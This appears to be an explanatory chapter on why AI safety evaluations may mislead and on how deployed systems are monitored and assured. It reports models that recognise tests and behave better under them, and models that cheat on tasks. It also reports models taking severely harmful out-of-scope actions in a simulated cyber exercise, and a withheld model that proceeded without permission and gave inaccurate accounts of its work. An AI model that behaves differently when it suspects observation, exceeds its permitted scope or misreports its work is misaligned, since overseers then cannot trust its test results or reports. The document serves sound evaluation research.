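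Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it believes are tests and 5% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 96% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in about 1.2% of tests but 4.6% of real tasks. Running more tests would measure the 1.2% more precisely but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not necessarily mean that the model concluded it was being tested or acted on the idea. Anthropic's automated audits measure the effect on behaviour more closely. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation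 awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge connected such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema's objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's misbehaviour rates up or down.

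OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. Counting what models write about tests may miss much of this awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

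Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that inserting it reduced such behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line at the start of a task to tell models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

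Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in records from OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of test cases, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

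The models often misjudged what the test was for, which seems to explain the result. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings. The rate was 23% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

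Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model's test result better or worse than its behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that, across six models, those with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. That is too few models to rely on, but if the pattern holds, a shop could use such a test to choose between two models. It could not use the test to estimate how often the chosen model will ignore a warning.

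Bad behaviour in a test still deserves attention when the model writes that everything is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because in AISI's experiments Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated.

### Tests built from real use

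Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks. OpenAI, for example, has a new model continue old user conversations. For coding agents, it has a second model simulate the tools' replies, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls, so the new agent can take steps the original agent never took.

The simulated replies can still reveal that the agent is being tested. If a simulated tracking tool tells the refund agent that a table arrived before the customer ordered it, a capable model may infer that the claim is artificial. OpenAI warns that an environment may seem realistic to one generation of models but artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving it.

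Developers can also compare their forecasts with the model's behaviour after release, as OpenAI did for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in its deployment simulation. If a shop's tests underestimated wrongful refusals by a factor of three for each of the last four versions, the shop could sensibly triple its next forecast. This is a more direct check than testing whether the model detected the test, because it measures the forecast error itself. But the correction is based on older models and may be too small for a new model that detects more tests.

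### Two results from 2026

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as its models showed when they broke into outside systems. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real, and that had no intended solution within its scope.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

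The fall from 80% to 30% is encouraging, but it is hard to say what it means for real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. As an estimate for real use, 30% is too high if they would have held back from a real target, and too low if they held back in some of the other 70% of cases because they suspected a test of their conduct. Anthropic is also cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulation.

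OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* reports that the company withheld the model because of how it performed in OpenAI's own tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

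Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that an agent that keeps going after an obstacle is also more likely to go past a limit. A test that measured only task completion would have counted the change as an improvement.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad test result can stop a release even after a company has announced a date, but it doesn't show how accurate the tests were. Because the model was never released, nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. Developers can make that comparison only for models that passed. They can therefore discover that a model they released is dangerous, but they can't find out whether one they held back would have been harmless. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, it was more likely than GPT-6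 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, so at least part of the communication problem remained.

### Watching a system after release

Because no test before release covers everything, developers usually expand a system's use in stages. The shop could begin in shadow mode, in which the agent processes real claims, but employees decide every claim themselves and then compare the agent's decisions with their own. The agent's mistakes don't affect customers in this mode, but staff can't learn how customers would react to its replies.

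Next, the agent might handle 1% of the shop's 5,000 daily claims, or 350 claims a week. In that week, the shop would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure if the agent fails on one claim in 100, but only a 3% chance if it fails on one in 10,000. Each stage also has to last long enough for errors to surface. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may take three weeks to complain, so a one-week stage would end before the shop heard about the error.

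At every stage, the shop should look for inputs that the agent isn't prepared for. Hodge and colleagues describe several kinds, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the intended setting of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within that setting but may appear in too few training pictures. The network may also have failed to learn a sign even though it appeared often enough in the training data.

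A simple detector measures how far an input is from the training data. If the photo-checker's training photographs have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, a picture with a brightness of 30 is 4.5 standard deviations away, and the shop can send it to an employee. Practical detectors compare many features at once. They can plausibly catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the sign that the network failed to learn, because it resembles the training data. They also raise false alarms. If a detector flags 2% of ordinary claims, the shop's staff will have 100 extra claims to read every day.

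Single inputs can look ordinary while the mix changes, as with gifts in December. To detect this kind of drift, banks that score loan applicants often use the population stability index. It compares the share of each category in the test data, *e*, with its current share, *a*, and adds up the following over all categories:

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

When gifts rise from 2% to 20% of claims and other claims fall from 98% to 80%, the index is 0.45. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index measures only changes in the inputs. It would stay at zero if the workshop added padding to its boxes, even though that change would make the old answers wrong. So the shop also needs employees to decide a random sample of recent claims again without seeing the agent's decisions.

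Even fresh labels can be misleading if the system influences them. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. To check for this, the researchers compared the rate of sepsis before and after the switch to the new version and found no significant difference. Testing both versions without showing alerts to staff would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

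### Changes after approval

Changes to a system weaken the evidence from earlier tests, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review planned changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each.

In December 2024, the FDA published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which sets out what such a plan should contain. The plan should describe each intended modification and the method for developing, testing and introducing it, including the results the new version must achieve. It should also assess the changes' benefits and risks. A modification outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could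 significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The shop could write a similar plan for its photo-checker. The plan might allow retraining on new photographs if the new version finds at least as much damage as the old one, both in a fixed test set and in pictures from the past three months. It would name the employee who approves the change and set the error rate at which the shop returns to the previous version.

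Retesting on the same data too often makes a pass less meaningful. If a team tests 20 versions that should all fail, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should keep a second test set for the version it has already chosen.

Such plans suit narrow changes that the developer controls. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. The shop should insist on a fixed model version in its contract and repeat all its tests when it moves to a new version.

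### The assurance case

The shop now has a proof about its payment tool, test results, reports from a staged rollout and a plan for changes. An assurance case combines these into one written argument that the system is good enough for a stated use. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe its parts as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

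A safety claim applies only under the conditions stated with it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that takes instructions in ordinary language. The case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use under the conditions that it runs in a simulator, other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and its sensor is a camera. Quoting the claim without those conditions could make SimLingo sound ready for public roads.

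For deployment D-31 of the refund agent, the top claim might be that the agent wrongly decides fewer than 1 in 200 refund requests for furniture sold within the country, and never refunds more than the price of an order. A short case, with invented results, could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never add up to more than the price of the order | Proof about the payment tool's code | Every refund goes through the tool, and the recorded price is correct |
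| The agent wrongly decides fewer than 1 in 200 test claims | 4 errors in 2,000 independent claims | The labels are correct |
| The rate also holds for real customers | No errors in 600 live claims that employees decided again | The sample is random, and the mix of claims stays similar |
| Updates do not undo these results | Fixed model version, and a full retest before each change | The supplier does not change the model under the same name |

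The argument is that the proof limits the size of a mistake, the tests and live sample limit how often mistakes happen, and control over changes keeps both results applicable. The last column shows where the case could fail. The December gifts would raise the error rate to 1.2% and make the third claim false, although every document in the evidence column would still be accurate. The shop should therefore link its drift monitor to the assumption behind that claim, so that a large shift reopens the case.

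Nancy Leveson objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that analysts should look for ways it is unsafe. For example, Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case that was supposed to identify fire hazards, but it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

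Anthropic presents its alignment argument for each new model as a list of changes from the previous one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepts that frequent releases more or less require this, but fears that the company will keep reusing an argument after it has stopped being convincing, because each change looks small. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 10%, the risk would end up 2.6 times as high. Comparing each release with the original model as well as the previous one would expose this increase.

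Defenders of assurance cases reply that writing the argument down lets others challenge it. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outside organisations check each case for completeness, consistency and authentic evidence. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify a model before deployment. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an early version of this kind of outside review for large language models.

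Independent review helps only if the reviewers do the work and can refuse approval. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the inquiry found that QinetiQ had approved the work when it should not have. A reviewer whom the developer pays, or who sees only the evidence the developer selects, may do no better. The shop can make habitual approval less likely by agreeing with its reviewer in advance which results would mean withdrawing approval. For example, they could choose eight or more wrong decisions in a monthly sample of 600 claims, which an agent that makes 1 mistake in 200 would produce only about 1% of the time.
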